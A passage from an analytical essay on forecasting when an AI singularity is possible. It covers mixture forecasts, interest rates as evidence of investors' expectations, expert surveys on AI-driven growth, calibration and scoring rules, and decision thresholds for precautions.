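The 20 per cent is little more than a guess, but raising it from zero to 100 per cent would move the answer only from 63 to 93 per cent. Complete ignorance about the world after a singularity therefore adds an uncertainty of s, which is 30 percentage points here.

The demographer could widen the range to restore the 90 per cent, but publishing the two conditional forecasts separately is more helpful. To reach 90 per cent, even a range that included every ordinary outcome would also have to include two-thirds of the outcomes after a singularity, and it might then be too wide to use. With separate forecasts, readers can choose their own value of s, and researchers can score the ordinary forecast if no singularity comes.

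The forecast for a world without a singularity may also differ from the old baseline. If a war or a ban on AI research prevents the singularity, it will probably affect population too.

### The effect of the horizon

The chance that something has broken the old process grows with time. If a break has the same probability q every year, the chance that the old process still holds after t years is (1 − q)^t.

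| Yearly chance of a break | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 95% | 84% | 69% |
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 17% | 2% |

Assume that the chance of a break is 2 per cent a year, and that a forecast range is right 90 per cent of the time under the old process and 20 per cent of the time after a break. The range then has a 77 per cent chance of being right after 10 years and a 35 per cent chance after 75 years. The same baseline can therefore be good enough for a ten-year budget but nearly useless for a sea wall meant to last 75 years.

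The yearly chance should cover every kind of break, including wars and collapses, and it may change over time. Someone who expects a singularity in the 2030s or not at all should use a high chance for those years and a low one afterwards.

Planners who can change course also need a baseline to hold for less time. A pension fund that revises its assumptions every three years relies on the old process lasting only until the next revision. If that process has a 2 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 94 per cent chance of lasting that long. A sea wall is hard to change once built, so its engineers need the baseline to hold for longer.

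### Why medians and means differ

A small chance of a singularity hardly changes the median forecast but can dominate the mean. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares published scenarios for economic growth. One uses estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which imply that AI will add about 0.12 per cent a year to output for ten years. Another follows Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more by the end of the decade.

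Combined with ordinary growth of about 2.07 per cent a year, Acemoglu's estimate makes the economy 24 per cent larger after ten years. Ten years of growth at 30 per cent would make it nearly 14 times as large. Suppose a forecaster gives the first scenario a 95 per cent chance and the second 5 per cent. The median forecast is growth of 24 per cent, but the mean is 87 per cent, and almost three-quarters of that comes from the second scenario. Lowering the second scenario's chance to 1 per cent reduces the mean to 37 per cent and leaves the median unchanged.

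The median of the combined forecast stays close to the ordinary forecast until s, the probability of a singularity, approaches one half. Suppose ordinary forecasts of growth follow a bell curve centred on 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a singularity would bring faster growth than any of them. The median is 2.1 per cent when s is 10 per cent, 2.6 per cent when s is 30 per cent, and 3.3 per cent when s is 45 per cent. Once s passes one half, the median jumps to a value from the singularity forecast. A survey that reports only medians can therefore show growth close to the ordinary forecast even if every participant sees a substantial chance of an upheaval. Forecasters can avoid this by also reporting the chance of an extreme outcome, such as growth above 10 per cent.

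A singularity might not show up in growth figures. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at 5 per cent a year until machines kill everyone within seconds. If he is right, an ordinary growth forecast could be accurate until then.

### Population, pensions and climate

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives conditional forecasts that its expert panel made in June and July 2026. The median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 85 by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and to 95 if it progresses rapidly. This rapid progress is much milder than a singularity, but the forecasts illustrate how to allow for one.

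If rapid progress has a 30 per cent chance, the experts' life expectancies of 85 without it and 95 with it average 88. A pension planner who used only that average would miss that rapid progress might also raise investment returns. A fund that pays $10,000 a year from age 65 needs about $164,000 at retirement if the pensioner lives to 85 and investments earn 2 per cent a year above inflation. If the pensioner lives to 95, the fund needs about $224,000 at the same return, but only about $154,000 if investments earn 5 per cent. Planners therefore need to work out the cost in each scenario before averaging, because lifespans and returns can change together.

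Longer lives also raise population. Once births and deaths are steady, a population is roughly the number of births a year multiplied by life expectancy. If life expectancy worldwide were 95 instead of 85, the same number of births would eventually support a population about 12 per cent larger. A singularity could raise the population much further by ending ageing, or reduce it to zero. An average of such different outcomes is a poor guide to any of them.

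For climate, even the direction of the adjustment is unclear. If economic output grew tenfold, emissions would rise unless emissions per unit of output fell by at least 90 per cent. Superhuman machines might achieve this with cheap clean energy, or they might use far more energy of every kind, including fossil fuels. Some parts of the forecast depend less on whether a singularity happens, because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. Even if machines ended all emissions in 2050, sea levels would keep rising for a long time unless the machines also found a way to cool the planet.

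Some forecasts may need little adjustment. The panel expects average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, whether AI progress is slow or rapid.

### What economists expect from rapid progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed conditional forecasts of economic growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the experts they invited completed it. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, but weighting the answers to correct for this changed the results very little.

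Participants forecast the American economy both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does most mental and physical tasks better than people, and as cheaply and reliably as people do them today. The instructions included a reminder that regulation and other obstacles could delay the use of such AI. The table shows the median forecasts of annual growth.

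| Group | Overall, late 2040s | Rapid progress, late 2020s | Rapid progress, late 2040s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall growth forecast of 2.5 per cent is higher than typical forecasts by government agencies and private forecasters, which are 2.0 per cent for the medium run and 1.7 per cent for the long run. But it is close to the recent growth rate of 2.4 per cent, even though the economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 per cent chance.

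The mixture formula explains why. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 38.6 per cent chance, moderate progress 47.4 per cent and rapid progress 14 per cent. Their median growth forecasts for the late 2020s were 2.0 per cent with slow progress, 2.6 per cent with moderate progress and 3.3 per cent with rapid progress. Weighting these by the probabilities gives 2.5 per cent, the same as their overall forecast. The economists had therefore included rapid progress but expected it to have a modest effect. If they had expected 30 per cent growth with rapid progress, the same probabilities would have given an overall forecast of about 6.2 per cent.

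Karger and colleagues also split the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into three parts. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84 per cent, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16 per cent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen for 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the disagreement among these economists was therefore about what capable AI would do to the economy, whereas the economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

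This result arises partly because the economists thought the scenarios would make little difference to growth. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. If two economists at those cut-offs agree that rapid progress would add about one point to growth, their overall forecasts differ by only 0.13 points. If they agree that it would bring 30 per cent growth, their forecasts differ by 3.7 points, so their disagreement about AI itself matters a great deal.

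### Good use of base rates, or a failure of imagination?

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that people adopt new technologies slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which all took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

On this view, the forecasts use base rates sensibly. Growth of 3.5 per cent would still be a large change, and the economy in 2050 would be about 25 per cent larger under rapid progress than in the economists' overall forecast. People would also still do some tasks in this scenario, and growth models suggest that output doesn't explode until machines have replaced nearly all labour.

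Others might say the economists didn't take the scenario seriously. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth in the late 2020s, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when people would have had more than 15 years to adopt the technology. Yet the forecast rises by only 0.2 points between the two periods. The economists also expected AI to assist with 62 per cent of working hours by 2050 in this scenario, so they didn't assume few people would use it. Electricity is also a doubtful comparison, because these machines can do most of the new jobs they create.

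Karger and colleagues suggest that participants may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. They also admit that participants may have interpreted "rapid" differently. For example, some assumed that AI's mental abilities would advance faster than robotics, which would leave more physical work to people.

The base-rate argument is convincing for 2030, but the forecast for 2050 looks low for a world where machines can do most jobs as cheaply as people. The economists were much less sure about that world. Their median 90th-percentile forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 7 per cent, so a typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth at least that fast. In the later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050 after rapid progress, with a one-in-ten chance of at least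 10 per cent. That panel includes many AI specialists, who also gave higher forecasts in the earlier study, so the difference doesn't show that opinion has shifted.

### What interest rates can show

Investors risk money on their expectations, so their behaviour offers another test. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that investors who expected either explosive growth or human extinction would drive up real interest rates (rates after inflation). People have little reason to save if they expect to be far richer soon or to die, and when fewer people save, borrowers have to offer more interest.

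The simplest version of the argument is a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. People's impatience and their yearly risk of death determine ρ, and σ measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. If ρ is 1 per cent and σ is 1, growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent gives one of 31 per cent. Economists usually put σ between 0.2 and 2, and even at 2, growth of 30 per cent would give a real rate of 16 per cent.

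There is some evidence for both halves of the argument. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, though the data cover only a few decades. Evidence about extinction is necessarily indirect. In a blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

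At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or investors were badly wrong, in which case people could profit by betting that rates would rise. They called interest rates the best outside-view evidence on when such AI would arrive, but advised readers to combine them with other models.

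Real rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year rate at 2.75 per cent. He thought this was still far too low to suggest that investors strongly expected growth of 10 per cent or more soon, but that 5 per cent growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Real Investment Advice (2026) reports that the rate was 3.05 per cent by mid-July, the highest since the Treasury reintroduced these bonds in 2010.

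### How much probability could bond prices hide?

The figure of 31 per cent assumes that investors are certain of explosive growth. A mixture gives a much smaller effect. Suppose a singularity would make a bond's payment worthless to its owner, because the owner would be either dead or so rich that more money made no difference. Investors would then pay only for the case in which no singularity comes:

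price = (1 − s) × ordinary price

A bond that pays $100 in 30 years, adjusted for inflation, costs about $55 today at a real rate of 2 per cent. If investors see a 30 per cent chance of a singularity before then, the price falls to about $39 and the rate rises to only 3.2 per cent. The same chance within ten years would raise the ten-year rate from 2 to 5.7 per cent. So interest rates are a much better test of a singularity in the next decade than of one by the 2050s.

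The Treasury sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.50 per cent in July 2026, which is hard to reconcile with investors seeing a large chance of a singularity by 2036. The 30-year rate of 3.05 per cent is much less informative, because nobody knows precisely enough what the ordinary rate would be without a possible singularity. The formula gives a 26 per cent chance of a singularity if that ordinary rate is 2 per cent, 15 per cent if it is 2.5 per cent, and only about 1 per cent if it is 3 per cent.

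### Why did rates rise?

Real rates have mostly fallen when investors got good news about AI, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were responsible for the rise in real rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied American government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. At some maturities, the interest rate fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted an earlier date for general AI.

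In a simple model, the falls mean that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or made extinction or unlimited abundance less likely. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted an early version of the research and answered its title question with "No". But Andrews and Farboodi think investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about it moves the price of bonds with no direct connection to AI.

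Several other explanations would allow rates to fall even if investors expected faster growth:

- AI might enrich people who own shares while reducing the incomes of the people who buy bonds, who would then save more.
- The gains might go mainly to wealthy people, who save a large share of their income.
- Faster growth might raise tax revenue and make government debt safer, as *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* argues.

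Andrews and Farboodi found little support for the explanation about government debt, because the cost of insuring that debt against default showed no clear pattern around the releases. They couldn't choose between the other explanations. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) complicates matters by finding that rates rose after companies released models that anyone could download.

Christensen and Rudebusch's *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (2026) finds that estimates of the natural real rate, the rate once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in the three-day periods around AI releases. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and news about monetary policy for none of it. Some jumps in market rates had nothing to do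 with AI, such as the increases that Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) notes after the "Liberation Day" tariffs and the start of the war between the United States and Iran.

The theory itself also faces objections. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect of economic growth on rates depends on the kind of growth. Chow and colleagues accept that rates might not rise if AI keeps inventing new goods, because people would still have good uses for extra money. People might even save more as a precaution if they thought AI might make them either rich or poor.

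Investors who expect a singularity may also have little reason to bet on it. The bet pays off in time to be useful only if other investors change their minds before the singularity arrives. Otherwise, by the time it paid off, the winners would be dead or no longer need the money. Low real interest rates are therefore good evidence that most investors don't expect a singularity within a few years, but weaker evidence that they are right.

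### Forecasting after a structural break

Economists use the term "structural break" for a lasting change in the process behind their data. They have several ways of dealing with one, but most work only after it has happened.

The productivity boom of the 1990s shows the difficulty. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, recalls that American output per hour grew by 3.6 per cent a year for about eight years, up from 1.7 per cent, and then went back to the old rate. A forecaster four years into the boom, with data from the 20 years before it, could average all 24 years and predict growth of about 2.0 per cent, which is 1.6 points too low if the boom continues. Using only the last four years gives 3.6 per cent, which is 1.9 points too high if the boom ends. Averaging the two forecasts gives 2.8 per cent, which is wrong by at most 1.1 points in either case. Many economists combine forecasts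 from long and short periods for this reason.

They can also test whether a break has occurred, but small breaks take a long time to confirm. If growth typically varies by two points from year to year, the number of years needed is roughly:

(2 × 2 / size of the change in points)²

A half-point change in growth would take 64 years to confirm, and a one-point change 16. Christensen and Rudebusch used daily bond prices partly because six years of economic data were too few to distinguish a new trend in interest rates from a temporary swing. A ten-point jump in growth would be obvious from a single year's figures, but forecasts made before that year would be wrong.

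To allow for breaks in advance, some economists use models in which the economy switches between states, such as expansion and recession. Because there have been many recessions, they can estimate how often the economy switches and how fast it grows in each state. A forecaster who wants to add a singularity to such a model has no past case to learn from, and so has to choose both its probability and its effects.

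## How should confident but mistaken beliefs about the coming century be weighed?

People can be confidently wrong about a singularity by dismissing one that later happens or by counting on one that never comes. They have made both mistakes about earlier technologies. The harm depends on how sure they are and what they do as a result.

### Four famous forecasts

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms were moonshine. Nine years later, physicists in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor. The speech is now a standard example of an expert wrongly ruling something out, but reports of it differ. The reference site Today in Science History gives the version in The Times, in which Rutherford applies the word to anyone who "expects a source of power from the transformation of these atoms". The historian Badash (1986) quotes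 a version limited to what people could do "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The popular phrase "the merest moonshine" comes from *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in Nature signed "A. F." that summarizes the speech without quoting it.

Rutherford was right if his claim was limited to the methods known in 1933, because nobody then knew how to get power from atoms, but he was badly wrong if it had no such limit. The physicist Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* (1967) that he was walking through London, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. Some retellings put this less than a day after the speech, but Szilard dated it only to the autumn. He had earlier read a novel by H. G. Wells that predicted atomic power and atomic bombs, but it hadn't occurred to him that the prediction might come true.

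Wilbur Wright's mistaken prediction also exists in several versions. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* has him telling his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but gives no source. According to Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*, Wilbur wrote that he had expected people to fly one day, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville later remembered the figure as a thousand years. All three versions were wrong, since the brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Wilbur made the prediction after a disappointing season in which their glider produced too little lift, although it had broken the distance record. He doubted they would ever resume their experiments, but they did, so his mistaken belief did little harm.

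Good thought it only "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would appear in the twentieth century. None did, but a well-calibrated forecaster who says this about ten events may be wrong about four of them.

Vinge set two deadlines in his 1993 paper. In the abstract, he predicted that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, or by 2023. In the main text, he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making claims like his for thirty years. Vinge (2010) reaffirmed the later window in *The Technological Singularity*, and it has four years left. The earlier deadline has passed, but it is hard to say whether the forecast failed, because people can disagree about whether the "means" existed in 2023.

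### What do systematic studies show?

Four stories can't show which mistake is more common, because people collect examples that fit their view of whether long-range forecasting works. For *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for large collections of old forecasts that someone had scored, and he also commissioned a new study. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from any of them.

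Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have progressed to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might or might not include a program that can only pass IQ tests. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check and was about 3 per cent too high. But if researchers score only the forecasts they can check, they will mostly score forecasts of things that governments already count, many of which change slowly. A good record on population is weak evidence that the same methods would work for machine intelligence.

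Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who was 50 per cent sure of each, but a poor one for someone who was 90 per cent sure. Most studies had no simple baseline, so an easy forecast counted as much as a hard one. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known forecasting exercises ever checked the forecasts afterwards, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

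*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various events were over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, including particular countries acquiring nuclear weapons and particular borders changing. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The specialists did better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on topics where specialists had no advantage in the short run.

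So at least some forecasts 25 years ahead contain useful information. But Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which forecasters had a reasonable chance of success, where between 5 and 25 per cent of cases change over 25 years. That excludes anything that has never happened. They also acknowledge small samples, crude measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and forecasters who had little time to think.

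They then rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Whether someone looks like a good forecaster can therefore depend on one large event that might have gone the other way.

Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who is very sure of a date. The analysis didn't cover people who denied that AI would come, so it isn't evidence that AI will arrive late or never.

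### What does "one in a million" imply?

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project published a calculator for working out how much to worry about AI. Users chose a probability that dangerous superintelligence would exist within a century, and the lowest option was 0.01 per cent. Some people complained that they could not enter one in a million or less. Scott Alexander replied with an essay arguing that hardly anyone can justify that much confidence.

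In one set of experiments, people answered true-or-false trivia questions and said how sure they were. When they put the chance of being wrong at 1 per cent, they were wrong about 20 per cent of the time. At one in 100,000 they were wrong 15 per cent of the time, and at one in a million 5 per cent, which is 50,000 times as often as they claimed. In another experiment, people gave a range that they were 98 per cent sure contained the number of entries in the Boston phone book, but about 40 per cent of the ranges did not contain the true number.

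These error rates probably don't apply directly to careful forecasts about AI. Trivia questions often have surprising answers, and some people may say "a million to one" when they just mean "very sure". But even if careful forecasters were a thousand times more reliable than the people in the experiment, they would still be wrong once in every 20,000 times they put the chance of error at one in a million, which is fifty times too often.

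Alexander also wrote that someone who is right to say "one in a million" could make a million equally confident predictions about the next century of technology and expect only one to be wrong. At 25 predictions to a page, the list would fill about 27 books the length of *War and Peace*.

His best argument, which doesn't depend on experiments, is that people might build human-level AI in many ways, and the total probability can't be lower than that of any one of them. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that genetic engineering will produce large numbers of people more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived, and a 1 per cent chance that they would then invent AI within the century. That route alone has a one in 10,000 chance. Or suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the level of a rat's brain, and a 10 per cent chance that researchers get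 that far this century. That route has a 1 per cent chance. Anyone who puts the chance of human-level AI this century at one in a million has to believe both routes are far less likely than this, even if they have never thought about either. They could get the first down to one in a million, for example, by lowering both of its probabilities to one in a thousand.

Extreme confidence is also common on both sides of the same question. Alexander looked at a survey of 1,400 LessWrong readers. About 80 were at least 99.9 per cent sure that there are intelligent aliens elsewhere in our galaxy, and about 170 were at least 99.9 per cent sure that there are none. At least 80 of these 250 people must be wrong, though at that level of confidence fewer than one should be. Similarly, if some people are 99.9 per cent sure that a singularity will come this century and others are 99.9 per cent sure that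 it won't, one of the two groups must be wrong.

Alexander's historical evidence is weaker. He wrote that experts who say a technology won't arrive have a very poor record, citing Rutherford and Wilbur Wright. But he didn't count the experts who were right, such as those who dismissed perpetual motion machines.

### When is a tiny probability justified?

Alexander accepted that people can sometimes say "one in a million" and be right. Anyone can safely say it about a particular ticket in a lottery with a hundred million tickets. They could even write the million predictions by going through a list of ticket-holders and saying that each will lose. He compared this to throwing a dart at a board that is red except for a millionth of its area, where the thrower needs no skill to be nearly certain of hitting red.

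A sceptic may be right to give a very specific singularity scenario a tiny probability. About 27,000 days remain in the century. Even if a singularity were certain to begin on one of them in one of a hundred cities, with every combination equally likely, the chance of any particular day and city would be about one in 2.7 million.

The broad claim that machines will surpass people by 2100, in any way and at any date before then, includes far more possibilities than any one scenario. A sceptic might argue that every singularity is still a very specific scenario, because so many things have to happen first. If it needed twenty independent steps, each with an even chance, the probability would be about one in a million. But the steps may not be independent, and other routes may skip some of them.

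The number of possible outcomes doesn't determine how likely each one is. Alexander gave the example of someone in 2015 who notes that about 150 million Americans could legally become president and concludes that Hillary Clinton's chance is one in 150 million. Polls showed that she was much more likely to win than a random citizen. It would be equally wrong to say that a singularity has a 50 per cent chance because it will either happen or not. The lottery player can justify a tiny probability by explaining how the draw works. A forecaster who gives human-level AI a tiny probability needs a similarly good explanation, and Nielsen objected that nobody has one.

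### The chance that the model is wrong

Someone may have a detailed model in which a singularity is almost impossible. They should still allow for the model being wrong. Let m be the probability according to the model, w the chance that the model is wrong, and v the probability of a singularity if it is. The formula for mixing two forecasts then gives:

overall probability = (1 − w) × m + w × v

If m is one in a million, w is 1 per cent and v is 10 per cent, the result is about 0.1 per cent, a thousand times the model's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if m were one in a billion. To keep that term below one in a million, the forecaster would have to put the chance of a mistake in the model below one in 100,000.

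Alexander's example was a group of investment bankers whose model gave their trading strategy a one in 10^135 chance of missing its targets in a given year. The strategy missed them the following year, during the financial crisis.

The formula also limits confidence that a singularity will come. Suppose a growth model implies that a singularity is practically certain this century, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is wrong. If the probability of a singularity is also 20 per cent when the model is wrong, the forecaster should give an overall probability of 84 per cent.

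But model error doesn't make everything fairly likely. Even if a lottery's organizers miscounted the tickets, any given ticket would still almost certainly lose, so v is tiny too. For a singularity, v has to be estimated another way, such as from a prior based on how long other fields took to reach ambitious goals. A sceptic who thinks that v is also one in a million doesn't need to correct their forecast, but has to defend that value of v separately.

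### How to score a confident mistake

A scoring rule assigns a forecast a penalty based on the outcome. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Under the Brier rule, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

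| Probability given to the event | Logarithmic penalty if it happens | Logarithmic penalty if it doesn't | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 13.8 | 0.000001 | 0.999998 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they state what they really believe. If someone believes that the chance is q but says p, their expected logarithmic penalty is:

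−q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p equals q. If the penalty were just the gap between the forecast and the outcome, without squaring it, the rule would encourage people to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance is 30 per cent would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so, but only 0.30 for saying zero. Open Philanthropy found that some studies of long-range forecasts had used rules that didn't reliably reward honesty.

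The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules are both proper, but they treat extreme confidence very differently. If a singularity happens, a forecast of one in a million receives nearly the same Brier penalty as a forecast of 1 per cent, but three times the logarithmic penalty. A forecast of zero receives an infinite logarithmic penalty.

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who said one in a million scores 0.11 better than one who said 10 per cent if the event doesn't happen, and 11.5 worse if it does. The more extreme forecast therefore has a lower expected penalty only if the true chance is below about 0.9 per cent.

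The same scoring applies to failed predictions of a singularity. Good gave no figure, but if "more probable than not" meant 60 per cent, his penalty is 0.92, not much more than the 0.69 for a forecast of 50 per cent. If Vinge's "surprised" meant that he was 90 per cent sure of his window, his penalty will be 2.3 if the window closes without a singularity. Someone who gave the window a 10 per cent chance would get the same penalty if a singularity occurred within it.

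### Why one outcome can't show calibration

A singularity would provide at most one outcome, too few to check anyone's calibration. If someone gives it a 10 per cent chance, whether it happens doesn't settle whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues make this point about AGI, and add that good calibration on short-range, well-defined questions may not carry over to long-range, vague ones. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' short-range records didn't carry over even to the well-defined AI questions.

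A single outcome can still be evidence about whose forecast was closer to the truth, but the strength of that evidence depends on what happens. Suppose one person gives a singularity this century a 10 per cent chance and a sceptic gives it one in a million. If it happens, the first person will have given that outcome 100,000 times the probability the sceptic did, which almost settles the argument between them. If it doesn't happen, the sceptic will have given that outcome only 1.11 times the probability the first person did, which settles nothing. A century without a singularity would therefore be almost no evidence that the sceptic was right to be so confident.

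### When does a mistake change a decision?

A forecaster's penalty isn't the same as the harm that their mistake does. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a loss of L in a singularity is worth buying when the expected loss, p × L, is more than C, or:

p > C/L

A mistaken probability does harm only if it leads to the wrong decision. Suppose the evidence justifies a 10 per cent chance of a singularity, and a government can spend $1 billion to prevent the $20 billion loss it would cause. The government should spend the money because the chance is above 5 per cent, the point at which the expected loss equals the cost of prevention. An adviser who estimates the chance at 40 per cent is far too high but still gives the right advice. Advisers who estimate it at 1 per cent and at one in a million both give the wrong advice, and following either leaves the government with the same expected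 loss of $2 billion instead of a cost of $1 billion.

Now suppose the loss would be $2 trillion. The threshold falls to 0.05 per cent, so the adviser who says 1 per cent gives the right advice, even though that estimate is ten times too low. Only the adviser who says one in a million still gives the wrong advice, and following it now leaves the government $199 billion worse off on average. Extreme confidence that there will be no singularity does the most harm when a cheap precaution could prevent an enormous loss.

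This also explains why the two scoring rules disagree. Imagine many people who rely on the same forecast p, each with a possible loss of 1 and a threshold c, with the thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the event happens, everyone whose threshold was above p went without the precaution and is worse off by 1 − c, and these losses add up to (1 − p)²/2. If the event doesn't happen, everyone whose threshold was below p wasted c, and the total is p²/2. In both cases, the total is half the Brier penalty.

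The logarithmic penalty instead weights each threshold c by 1/(c × (1 − c)), so decisions with very low thresholds count for much more. Each tenfold range, such as 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, adds 2.3 to the penalty of someone whose forecast was below it. The four such ranges between one in a million and 1 per cent account for the whole gap between 13.8 and 4.6. The Brier rule is a fair measure for someone whose decisions mostly have thresholds like 20 or 60 per cent, but the logarithmic rule is better for someone responsible for cheap precautions against disasters.

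### Comparing the costs of the two mistakes

Wrongly expecting a singularity can cost an individual more than failing to expect one. Someone who saves $10,000 a year from age 40 to 65 and earns 3 per cent a year above inflation will have about $365,000. If they instead save nothing because they expect a singularity to make them either rich or dead, and it doesn't come, they will have none of this. If they save and a singularity does come, they will have given up as much as $250,000 of spending.

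In this case, saving is a precaution in case no singularity happens. Suppose that being without the savings would be three times as bad for this person as giving up the spending. They should then save if the chance of no singularity is above a third. Someone who puts the chance of a singularity by then at 5 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent should both keep saving, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before deciding.

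Mistakes also do less harm if people can correct them. If this person stops saving at 40 and starts again at 45, they lose about $96,000 of the final sum. But someone who gives up a career or decides not to have children may not be able to reverse the decision.

Sarma and colleagues consider what happens if a government misjudges when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives in the early 2030s and the government hasn't prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators may have to improvise. If the government prepares and the technology doesn't arrive until 2050, it will have paid early for technical experts and ways of testing AI, which would be useful anyway. Preparing too early therefore looks safer than preparing too late.

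But preparing for the wrong thing can also do harm. Rules written too early may favour large companies that can afford to comply, concentrate power in a few laboratories, and prevent people from using AI for defence. They may also discourage research, and the lost discoveries can't be counted. Sarma and colleagues warn that these harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and arrive late, while a disaster would be vivid and have an obvious cause. The comparison therefore depends on the precaution. If no singularity comes, banning a useful technology for twenty years would be a far more harmful mistake than hiring fifty experts.

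### Can enormous stakes justify anything?

The threshold C/L approaches zero as L grows. Suppose that a catastrophe would prevent 10^20 future lives and that people value each of them at one dollar. A $1 billion precaution would then be worth buying if it had at least a one in 100 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. People could claim a chance that high for almost any project.

The problem is named after Blaise Pascal, who argued in the seventeenth century that even a small chance of an infinite reward justified the finite sacrifices of a religious life. In a modern version called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands a wallet and threatens an enormous harm if the owner refuses. However little the owner believes the threat, the stranger can make the threatened harm large enough to outweigh that doubt. Sarma and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in AI policy, where people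 can defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

One response is to ignore every probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But which risks fall below the limit depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 10 per cent risk could consist of 200,000 separate scenarios, each with a chance of one in two million. Someone who applied the limit to each scenario separately would ignore the whole risk.

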